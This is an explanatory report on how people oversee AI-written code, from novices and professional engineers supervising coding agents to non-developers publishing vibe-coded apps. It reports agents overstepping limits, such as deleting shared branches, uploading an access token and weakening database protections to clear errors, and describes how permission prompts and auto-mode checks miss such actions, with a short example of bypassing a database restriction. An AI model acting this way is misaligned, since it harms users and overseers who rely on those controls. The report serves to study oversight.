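A low quiz score doesn't prove that someone would miss a flaw in front of them. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, came closer to testing this with 32 students who had taken one programming course. For each of five problems, the students read a description and predicted the right results for three inputs. Then they read a function written by Code Llama, an older model from Meta, and predicted what it would actually return. Half of the functions were faulty. This one should reverse each word in a list and then sort the list:

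```python
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
words.sort()
words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
return words
```

The third line reverses each word back to its original spelling. Given "cat" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "tac", but it returns "dog" and "cat".

Students got all three predictions about the code right in only 32.5% of the 160 attempts, compared with 59.3% for predictions about the description. They did significantly worse when the code was faulty. Although the researchers had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students gave the result the description called for at least once when the code would have returned something else.

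Zi and colleagues attribute this to automation bias. That may be part of it, but a student who can't follow the code can judge it only by the description, and would give the same answer even without trusting the AI. More than half of the students encountered Python features they had never seen, such as `[::-1]`, which reverses a word. Sixteen sensed at some point that a piece of code was wrong but could not predict its output, and six of those could not connect the bug with what the code was meant to do.

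A much larger classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), looks more encouraging. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues planted errors in generated code for 917 students in a first C course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task to GPT-4o-mini, and if its program passed the hidden tests, the system usually swapped it for a version with a small error, such as counting each negative number twice. When a planted error came first in a session, students dealt with it immediately in 89.9% of cases. For errors the AI had made by itself, usually because the request was unclear, the figure was 51.2%.

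The 89.9% overstates how well the students found errors. About a third of them responded by asking the AI again, which they could do without reading any code. This counted as a success if the AI's next program would have passed before the system planted an error in it too. Just over two thirds edited the code themselves, and 92.2% of those got it working, so students repaired about 62% of these first planted errors by hand. That is a good result for beginners, but the lab's instructions warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could see from the failed tests which programs were wrong. The experiment shows that many beginners can repair a small error once they have been alerted to it. Pădurean and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not show whether the exercise made students better at this.

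Both studies concern correctness, while *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) concerns security. The researchers gave 61 students in an undergraduate security class an assistant that they had secretly altered to suggest insecure code. All had at least two years of programming experience, and 51 had completed a security course. The two tasks, encrypting data and running system commands, did not mention security, and the suggested code worked.

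In the encryption task, 58 of the 61 students handed in the insecure version. Two of the other three avoided it by naming a secure method in their request. Only one student received the insecure suggestion and replaced it, and the same student was the only one who judged the code in the second task and removed the risky setting. That setting is dangerous only if untrusted text can reach the command, so some students may have considered it harmless in a small exercise, but this would not explain why they accepted the weak encryption.

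Of the 31 students who had said they distrusted the security of AI code, 28 submitted the insecure encryption. The other three were the only students in the study who avoided it, and Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism is a useful first step. But none of the other 30 students avoided it, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The assistant also used a small, old model and was designed to make insecure suggestions, so the 95% failure rate does not predict how often students would fail with ordinary tools. The result does show that a security course helps little when the assignment gives students no reason to think about security.

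### Which skills help when nobody sees the code

Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, tested whether programming knowledge helps people who never read the code. They studied 100 students from Zurich universities who had all taken an introductory computer science course. They built a platform that resembles commercial app builders but hides all the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 did the programming. Students tried out small sample applications, such as a meal planner, and then had to reproduce or extend them by prompting.

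Scores on a computer science test correlated with the quality of the finished applications at r = 0.39, and scores on a short technical essay at r = 0.29. Controlling for general reasoning ability reduced the first correlation to 0.28, which was still significant, and the second to 0.19, which was not. Together, the two skills accounted for about a fifth of the variation in quality, and computer science skill uniquely accounted for roughly twice as much as writing skill did.

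Computer science students could not have gained their advantage by reading the code, so it must have come from how they described the application, tested it or broke the work into steps. Better prompts statistically accounted for about half of the link between writing skill and results. Practice with AI didn't seem to help. More frequent users of language models did slightly worse (r = −0.26), perhaps because weaker writers in this group also used them more.

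Every participant had taken a computer science course, so the study doesn't show how much worse complete beginners would do, and its correlations don't prove that teaching either skill would improve results. It measured only visible features, in applications that needed no server and held nobody else's data, so a student could get full marks for an application with a serious vulnerability. Thorgeirsson and colleagues also gave students a working sample, with a banner that listed the features they had not tried. A novice has no comparable sample showing that a profile page should refuse some requests.

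### The case for letting novices use AI

There is also a reasonable case for beginners using assistants, which let them make things they otherwise could not, explain code at any hour, and may produce safer code than they would write alone. Supporters can cite the 20 of 21 participants who finished in Prather's study, as well as *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023). In that paper, developers with GitHub Copilot completed a small web server 55.8% faster, and the researchers saw promise for people moving into software careers. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

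*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a newer survey of 331 Microsoft developers, reports that 36.9% described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and that developers learned new skills with AI. These are professionals' own accounts of their progress. The main difficulty, also in the survey's conclusion, is that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so a person still has to judge it.

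The Gemini experiment offers some support on security, since people without security experience who used the paid version did at least as well as those with such experience. In the formula, a better assistant lowers f, the number of flaws in each change. The novice's detection rate does not change, and the remaining flaws are those the assistant also failed to detect.

The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. *AI-Generated Traces for Novice Programmers* (2026) tested traces at two universities. A trace shows step by step what a program does as it runs. Students who had the traces at TU Delft did better immediately afterwards, mainly on one kind of loop, but there was no significant difference overall at the University of Toronto. Zi's students found it difficult to follow a program step by step, so traces are a sound idea, though students have to read them to benefit.

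### Teaching people to review

Some teachers have therefore made reviewing generated code part of their courses. A ban on AI would be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) reports the strongest test of this approach, with 220 students in an algorithms course at Purdue University. In each of six assignments, half of the students solved a difficult problem, while the others had ChatGPT attempt it and then looked for mistakes in its answer. The groups swapped roles halfway through the term. Students got higher homework marks when they were evaluating, but the groups' scores did not differ significantly on either the midterm or the final exam.

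Reviewing had no obvious benefit or harm. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the exercise was worth only 10 of the 100 points in each assignment, and both groups had done both kinds of work by the final exam. Because the exams tested algorithms, students might have become better at finding faults in an AI's answers without this showing in their marks.

Other courses make students explain the code. In *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026), students may use AI but have to meet a teaching assistant for a few minutes. They first describe the problem and their solution in plain English with the code hidden, then go through the program and answer questions about it. Someone who had only pasted in error messages until the program worked would find this difficult. *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning*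 (2026) describes a tool that checks students' code for problems on a checklist, such as unclear comments and duplicated code, but doesn't give them ready-made fixes. Both methods make students work on the code themselves, much as Shen and Tamkin's better learners did by choice. To address security, the interview or checklist would also have to cover who is allowed to do what.

Park and colleagues gave each student a security report that showed the vulnerable lines in their own submission and explained the cause. Among the 21 students whose answers the researchers could compare, the number who distrusted the security of AI code rose from 10 to 15, and more named specific risks. The students did not get another programming task, so it is unknown whether they would have caught the next flaw. Most of those who distrusted AI code at the start had submitted the insecure version anyway, so teaching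 students only to distrust AI code is unlikely to be enough.

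## How experienced engineers supervise coding agents

Experienced engineers usually have the mental model that novices lack, and can compare generated code with it. With inline completion, they could do this every few lines, but a coding agent delivers a finished feature. Engineers now agree on a plan with the agent, decide what it may do without approval, stop it if it goes wrong, and read the final change.

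Each step shows the engineer something different. On the club's profile page, that affects which flaws they have a chance of catching.

| Step | What the engineer sees | What they can catch | What gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A description of the intended work | A design that trusts whatever member number the browser sends | A permission check that the plan promises and the code lacks |
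| Answering permission prompts | One command or edit at a time | An unwanted package, or a command that would delete members' records | A fault spread over several edits that each look fine |
| Watching and interrupting | The agent's progress | A wrong approach, or work nobody asked for | Anything that looks like normal progress |
| Reading the final change | The added and removed lines | The missing comparison, if they think of it | Flaws in code the agent did not touch, or in a diff too long to read properly |

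Very long runs were still unusual at the start of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes in late September, but this figure later fell somewhat. An engineer can follow most of what happens in a median turn, but few people will watch the screen throughout one of the longest.

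### Plans and small steps

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 engineers work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience, and the 13 had a median of nine. Each of the 13 spent 45 minutes in a video call working on a task they had brought, thinking aloud, and then gave a half-hour interview. Most used Cursor or Claude Code.

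Eleven of the 13 engineers were building something new, and all 11 kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft by the agent, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had at least 70 steps, but their owners never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all participants was about two steps per prompt. One engineer listed three steps for a new scoring feature and told the agent to do only the first.

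Working in small steps keeps each diff short enough to read, and a bad idea takes less work to fix in a plan than in finished code. Users also seem to read plans. Anthropic reported in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default, that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Users may reject a sound plan because they wanted something else, but rejecting a plan normally requires an opinion about its contents.

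A plan helps with security only if it is specific about security. A knowledgeable reader can find something to object to in "update the record with the submitted member number", but not in "add secure profile editing". In the prompts that Huang and colleagues analysed, the ten most common kinds of information included technical terms, file names and interface details but not security, although a security rule could have been counted as a requirement. In the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, detailed technical prompts made old flaws more likely to return, so a long plan that leaves out who may edit what could be worse than a short one.

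### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Permission prompts are meant to stop an agent from doing damage while it works. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log in which agents deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database. An attentive person could have refused each of these actions. Two engineers in Huang's study refused packages that their agents tried to install, which is useful given how many unnecessary packages agents added in Andročec's larger experiment.

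Approval prompts come often, and nearly all are for harmless actions. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of prompts at the time of Anthropic's post and 97% by August 2026.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of proposed commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. The important number is how often people approve the rare dangerous command, which Anthropic measured in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one.

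Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The difference is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own at risk. An engineer connected to a company's customer database has more reason to read the approval prompt, so careful professionals doing important work would probably stop more than 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic also published the result as part of its case for replacing manual approval with auto mode, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode let through, and 110 got past both.

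Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Without auto mode, these users would realistically work with no checks at all.

In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, auto mode missed 17%. Anthropic conceded that this is arguably a step backwards for people who review each action carefully. In the August announcement, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

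Neither kind of approval does much to catch flaws in the code itself. Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check by the second model, because people can review them later in the version history. An agent could write the faulty profile page without triggering any check. In manual mode, the engineer would see a prompt for the edit but might approve it without reading the code. People who turn off prompts to save time need to spend some of that time reviewing the finished change, and nobody has measured how many do.

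### Letting the agent run

The autonomy study found that as people use Claude Code more, they let it run with full automatic approval more often but also interrupt it more. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

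"Experienced" here means experienced with the tool. The study did not divide users by how long they had been programming, so its new and experienced groups could both include newly qualified developers and veteran engineers. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

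The rise in automatic approval looks like the complacency that reliable machines tend to encourage. Anthropic instead interprets it as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble, noting that people also interrupt more often, which they would be unlikely to do if they had lost interest. It argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

The rise in interruptions is some evidence of vigilance, but weaker than it seems. Someone who reviews each action before it runs can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop it mid-run, so interruptions could rise even while total attention falls. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. The study reports the trends in automatic approval and interruptions separately,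 so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt.

The reasons for interrupting are mixed too. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 32% to users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing by hand. Some of the corrections must have prevented flaws, though others probably came from people who had forgotten to mention something.

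At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help or because they were paying less attention. The number of interventions isn't enough to tell which, because it leaves out problems that nobody noticed.

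Human involvement was also lower on complicated work. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds, since its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Involvement falls partly because nobody can approve each of several hundred steps, but this means there is less supervision of the work in which mistakes are hardest to find afterwards.

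Agents are harder to watch when an engineer runs several at once. In Huang's survey, 31 of the 99 respondents used more than one. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. He goes back to approving actions one by one when the work touches other teams, such as when the agent reviews a pull request for him. This is a customer's story on a vendor's website, but the rule sensibly saves close attention for actions that affect other people.

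Interrupting the agent helps with problems that show up in its behaviour, such as a deleted folder or a poor design choice. But a missing permission check shows up only in the code, so even a vigilant user would have trouble catching the profile flaw this way.

### Reading the final change

Nine of Huang's 13 engineers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. One wrote his own code and used the agent mainly to explain an unfamiliar project. The other three set the requirements, let the agent do the programming and did not necessarily read the code. They monitored the agent's decisions and tried out the program, and one of them used a debugger to track down faulty behaviour.

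The three were all working on tasks outside their usual field, while the nine who read everything were working within theirs. (The paper is inconsistent about one of the nine, describing the task as outside their field in one place and inside it in another.) One of the three, with five years of experience, was building a login system and checked it through its user interface. A login system that admits authorized users may also admit unauthorized ones, as did the application in Deng's audit that never compared passwords.

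The title's claim that professionals don't vibe is therefore a little too strong, and the paper acknowledges in its conclusion that they may not always read agent-written code. An engineer working outside their own field still plans better than a beginner and is more suspicious of odd behaviour, but may not be much better at judging the code. This may be one reason why years of experience barely predicted who found vulnerabilities in the studies of code review.

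The participants also knew that two researchers were watching them, which would make most people more careful. Most of the participants joined through the researchers' own contacts. The survey targeted people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and only 6% of those invited responded. Huang and colleagues did not plant any flaws or check what the engineers had missed, so the study describes how professionals review code but not how well their reviews catch flaws.

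Careful review also takes time. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR gave 16 developers 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to Huang and colleagues, the developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's generations, and 75% said they read every line of AI-written code.

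These developers read a lot of AI-generated code that they then threw away. Their tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Reviewing and discarding suggestions probably explains part of the slowdown, but the projects were also large, and the developers knew things about them that the AI could not.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, although they had actually slowed down. If experts can be this wrong about how long their own work took, their reports of reading every line also deserve some caution.

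The slowdown finding is out of date. In a February follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. The intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both include no effect. METR thinks the true saving could be much higher, because some developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI never entered the experiment. METR also found that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took. This also makes it harder to measure how long anyone spent reviewing a particular change.

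### Better readers with more to read

Experts therefore catch a larger share of flaws than other users, at least in their own field, but they also have far more code to review. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The careful reviewer in the earlier example caught 45% of the flaws. If that reviewer had eight times as many changes to review, with the same number of flaws in each, they would have to catch about 93% to release no more flaws than before. If they still caught 45%, the agent's code would have to contain an eighth as many flaws per change.

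Eight times as much code does not necessarily contain eight times as many flaws, because agents can write wordy code and some of the extra code may be tests or small tools that customers never use. Anthropic is also not a typical employer. But Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar trend in the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates are rough because AI models produced them. Reading code is faster than writing it, but properly reading several days' worth would still take much of the day.

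Data from ordinary companies suggest that review is not keeping up. Michels and colleagues describe data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which tracks how software teams work. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the developers' individual gains. The rise in bugs per developer could reflect more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, because the measure accounts for the number of changes, though not their size. Since these are trends over time, factors other than AI may have contributed.

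According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans did not necessarily examine all of those changes, because a person can redirect an agent once and then accept the result without reading it. The other 12% may also have been reviewed. In April, The Decoder reported Google's statement that AI generated 75% of its new code and that developers then reviewed it.

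Many professionals try to keep agents away from the most sensitive work. In Huang's autumn 2025 survey, all eight respondents who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks considered agents unsuitable for them, and five of the seven who mentioned security-critical code considered agents unsuitable for that. By May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, so at some companies agents now write most of the code that customers depend on. A mistake in the club's profile page puts the club's own members at risk, but if an engineer approves the same mistake in an account service that a dozen products share, it reaches the users of all of them.

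## How non-developers release software that nobody has read

An engineer who approves a faulty profile page has at least had the chance to read its code. When a small club's secretary makes the same page with an app builder, quite possibly no human reads the code before members enter their home addresses. The secretary judges the app by what is on the screen, which doesn't show several of the choices that make it safe or unsafe.

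### From a description to a public website

Suppose the secretary asks for a members' area where people can log in and update their details, with a map of meeting places. The secretary logs in to the preview as a test member, changes a phone number, checks the map and publishes the app. The secretary didn't specify who may read the table of members, where to keep the key for the map service, whether strangers may open the site, or how the server should treat someone who hasn't logged in. The AI and the platform's default settings determined all of that.

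| Choice | What the secretary sees | What an outsider may find after a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Database permissions | Each member's own details | Every member's details |
| Where to keep keys | A working map | A secret key in the page's code |
| Who can open the app | A link to send to members | The same app, through a search engine |
| Where to check logins | A login page that rejects wrong passwords | Data that the server sends without any login |

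A key is a string of characters that identifies a program to another service. A browser has to download a page's code to run it, so any visitor can read a key in that code. Some keys are harmless there, but others, such as the key to a paid AI service, let anyone who copies them run up charges on the owner's account. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz on one exposed site, describes secrets in browser code as a recurring pattern in vibe-coded applications.

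The setting that controls who can open an app is easier to understand, but it is also easy to overlook. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports, citing researchers, that some app builders made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and that search engines had indexed many of these apps. Someone who has sent a link to only five colleagues may well think the app is private.

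Login checks are harder to judge. If the app checks logins only in the browser, an outsider can skip the login page and send requests straight to the server. The secretary could type a wrong password, see the app reject it, and conclude that the login works.

A non-developer needs to know the right words to ask for more secure code. Engadget's *5 safety practices to know before vibe coding*, a guide for beginners, suggests telling the AI to parameterize queries, sanitize inputs, enable row-level security and limit how often someone can repeat an action. People can copy the list into a prompt without understanding it. This is probably worth doing, because a paragraph of security requirements halved the confirmed flaws in Andročec's smaller experiment. They still need to find out whether the AI has met the requirements. If no engineer is available, the guide recommends asking the AI to examine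 its own work, then asking other models, and using a scanning tool.

### A table that any visitor can read

Several of the best-known exposures happened because row-level security was missing. This feature of some databases controls who can read or change each row of data. Many vibe-coded apps store their data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases. The code in a visitor's browser can query such a database directly, using a public key that is the same for everyone.

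The club's table of members might look like this:

| user_id | name | phone | address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Ana | 555 0101 | 3 Mill Lane |
| 102 | Ben | 555 0102 | 18 Station Road |
| 103 | Carla | 555 0103 | 7 Church Street |

When Ana opens her profile, her browser asks for one row (`eq` means "equals"):

```
members?select=name,phone,address&user_id=eq.101
```

The page shows Ana's details and nobody else's, so the app seems to keep members' data apart. But the restriction is part of the request, and visitors control the requests that their browsers send. Anyone can look up the request in the browser's built-in tools and send a shorter one:

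```
members?select=*
```

The asterisk asks for every column, and without the condition on the user number, the database returns every row.

Row-level security puts the restriction in the database, where visitors can't remove it. An example from Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, adapted to the club's table, takes only a few lines:

```sql
ALTER TABLE members ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "read own row" ON members
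  FOR SELECT USING (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The first line turns on the protection. The policy then lets people read a row only if its user number matches the account they are logged in to. The short request now returns Ana's own row to her and nothing to a stranger.

With this policy alone, members can't save changes, because the policy covers only reading and the database refuses anything that no policy allows. The secretary would soon notice that the Save button had stopped working and ask the AI to fix it. The proper repair is another policy that lets members change their own row. A cruder one also gets the button working:

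```sql
CREATE POLICY "allow all" ON members
  FOR ALL USING (true);
```

The condition `true` holds for every row and every visitor, so this policy lets anyone read and write the whole table. Row-level security is still switched on, and the secretary has good reason to think the repair worked. Deng and colleagues audited 200 applications and found cases where agents had weakened protections to clear errors.

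### Checking an explanation instead of the code

Someone who can't read code could still read a plain-language account of what it does. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested how well this works for people in marketing, sales and business development. All had a degree and used marketing data at work at least monthly, but none had professional experience of programming or data science.

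In the first survey, ten people each judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a fictional television company. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, had written and run the code. Participants saw only a description of the methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code and corrected where necessary. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. Their pay was $8, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus.

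All ten marketing and sales professionals still overlooked some flaws that could have led to bad business decisions, and nobody consistently caught any one kind of serious flaw. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. In another, it looked for the causes of sudden sales peaks without considering holidays, and most of them didn't object.

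Participants could handle some technical material, as nearly three quarters of the flaws they found involved it. They often noticed faulty logic in the description but tended to overlook missing steps, and none of them named a variable that the AI should have added in the first task.

This matters for security because a missing permission check is an omission too. The club's secretary would also be in a worse position than Virk and Liu's participants, who knew about marketing and had a complete and accurate explanation to read. Sun and colleagues found that agents seldom point out flaws in their own work when they hand it over.

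Every participant received the warnings, so the study doesn't measure how much they helped. It does show that people miss serious flaws despite a warning, a reason to look for them and a financial incentive. Most of the code reviewers in Braz's study who had missed a vulnerability also did no better after a warning.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu changed the explanations. Eighteen new participants each judged four analyses laid out in numbered steps and four that also gave two alternatives for the AI's decisions. In one task, eight of the nine people who saw only the numbered steps noticed that the AI had tried just one price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found more flaws, though often not the ones the alternatives related to. The groups were small, but the results suggest that a clear layout can help people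 notice a simple mistake, while extra technical choices may distract them from it.

Llama 3.1 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the participants' trouble noticing what was missing depends less on the model.

### Lovable's showcase

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Replit, examined a website called Linkable, made with Lovable. It generated personal websites from LinkedIn profiles. By changing a request, much as in the club example, Palmer obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes what followed. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.)

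Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, wrote a script that opened the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase, recorded the requests each page made, and tried to fetch everything from the same sources. It found 303 inadequately protected access points in 170 of the projects (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys. The showcase's own list of projects had the same weakness, which let the researchers obtain it.

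The script never logged in or went beyond the homepages, so it may have missed many flaws. But Palmer doesn't say how many of the 170 projects exposed anything sensitive, and a showcase is not a random sample of Lovable apps. The finders also had a commercial interest in the result, because Replit competes with Lovable. Still, a Palantir engineer independently reported the same weakness in April and said they had extracted home addresses, personal debts and keys.

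In late April, Lovable introduced a security scan. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a policy, not whether the policy was right, so the "allow all" policy would have passed. When Palmer returned to Linkable a month later, it restricted logged-in users, but Palmer could bypass the restrictions by deleting the part of the request that identified the user. Palmer could then read the data and add a record marked as paid without paying.

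A Lovable employee maintained Linkable, so it is not a good example of a non-developer's mistake. Nobody has identified the builders of the 170 projects. Palmer and Low suspected that many users did not understand row-level security. They are probably right, but they didn't ask any users.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and chat, attracted wide attention soon after its launch in January 2026. Its founder said they had vibe-coded it without writing any code. On 31 January, researchers at Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a Supabase key in the code their browser had downloaded.

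Supabase intends this kind of key to be public, and with proper row-level security it only identifies the project. Moltbook had no such protection, so the key gave access to the whole database. Wiz could read about 35,000 email addresses, the login tokens of 1.5 million agents, and private conversations, some of which contained keys to people's OpenAI accounts. An attacker could have used the tokens to post as any agent on the site.

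Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed several attempts to fix every flaw. After the first repairs protected the private data, Wiz found that it could still edit anyone's posts. It then discovered more exposed tables, one with more than 29,000 email addresses. The last repair came a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. An ordinary visitor would have noticed nothing wrong during this time, and without Wiz, the team might have stopped after the first repairs.

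The founder is not a typical non-developer either. The Biggish's *Moltbook's database exposed 1.5M API keys* names the founder as Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI. The founder also spoke of having "a vision for the technical architecture", which most people who order an app in plain English do not have. The case still shows what can happen when nobody reads the code. If people who work in technology can release databases that any stranger can open, people with less technical knowledge are unlikely to do better on their own.

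### Red Access and the 5,000 applications

In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Red Access reported finding more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets made with app builders or hosted on related services. Press accounts differ on how many contained sensitive data. Axios reported that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. Futurism, summarizing a WIRED article, reported that 5,000 had almost no security and that 40% exposed sensitive data.

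Roughly 5,000 of the assets looked corporate, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data, according to Red Access's own article, which The Hacker News (2026) published as a partner's contribution. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* reports the same breakdown. The number of sensitive exposures is therefore a little over 2,000, or about 0.5% of everything the firm found. This count covers only apps that looked corporate, so it leaves out any personal apps that exposed private information.

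Red Access sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity, and its article ends with an offer of a free audit. However, Axios confirmed some of the exposures by looking at several apps itself. The exposed data included internal financial information from a Brazilian bank, details of clinical trials in the UK, and a cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. Some of it was no longer public by the time the story appeared.

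The platforms disputed parts of the account. Lovable said the report it received contained no addresses or technical details that would let it investigate. Base44, another app builder, also complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses, and said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Replit's chief executive said Red Access had given Replit only 24 hours before going to the press.

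Of the three cases, this one probably involves the most non-developers. Red Access describes the builders as competent employees who were solving problems at work without involving the IT department. TechTarget gives examples, such as a human resources coordinator who makes a staff directory with salary bands and shares the link internally, unaware that outsiders can open it. But neither account establishes whether the people who built the 2,000 apps could program, and some may have been developers in a hurry. None of the three cases therefore provides a rate of exposure for non-developers.

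### Whose job is it to configure the app?

Lovable denied that the flaw in the public catalogue was its own. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's entry, labels it "disputed". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and gives the reason for the dispute, which is that each Lovable customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. A year later, according to Futurism, a spokesperson said Lovable equips people to make secure apps, but that configuring an app is "ultimately the creator's responsibility".

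Replit and Base44 gave Axios similar responses. Replit's chief executive said people should expect a public app to be accessible and can make it private with one click. Base44 said a public app is like any other public web page, and that being visible doesn't mean it has been breached.

Palmer thinks platforms should make safe settings the default, not leave security to users or blame them when something goes wrong. Futurism points out that the same companies advertise that people can create software just by describing it. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that educating the whole world about security isn't feasible, citing his mother, who builds things with Lovable and is unlikely to think about "role-based access".

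The platforms have the better case on visibility. Most people can understand a choice between public and private if the app builder shows it to them, and many apps are meant to be public. A platform can't easily tell a restaurant's menu from a company's internal price list. The case is weaker if apps are public by default and creators have to find the setting themselves, because those who never see it haven't really chosen to make their apps public.

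It is much weaker for database permissions, because accepting responsibility in the terms of service doesn't give anyone the knowledge to exercise it. The secretary can't see the policy and couldn't judge it if they did. Even a conscientious creator who ran Lovable's first scanner might have been falsely reassured.

The creator must still do some of the job. Clubs differ on whether members should see each other's phone numbers, so the AI can't infer what this one wants. The secretary can easily answer that question in plain English, and the platform could then do the technical work it offers, turning the answer into a correct policy.

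This division matters most to people on neither side of it. Axios reports that Red Access found summaries of conversations between doctors and patients in a hospital's app, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. The patients had not agreed to any platform's terms, and probably did not know that an employee had built the app.

### When there is little to lose

Many apps made by non-developers store nothing that would interest a stranger. The non-developers in Fawzy's survey used vibe coding for paid work much less often than the professionals. Someone who makes a quiz for a birthday party can reasonably skip the security review. If the app stores no personal data and is taken down after the weekend, a missing database policy makes no practical difference.

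Red Access's numbers fit this picture, since only about 1.3% of the assets it found looked corporate. Its scan covered only publicly accessible assets, so the total excludes private tools. This is also a reason not to treat the number of flaws per application in Deng's audit as a measure of harm.

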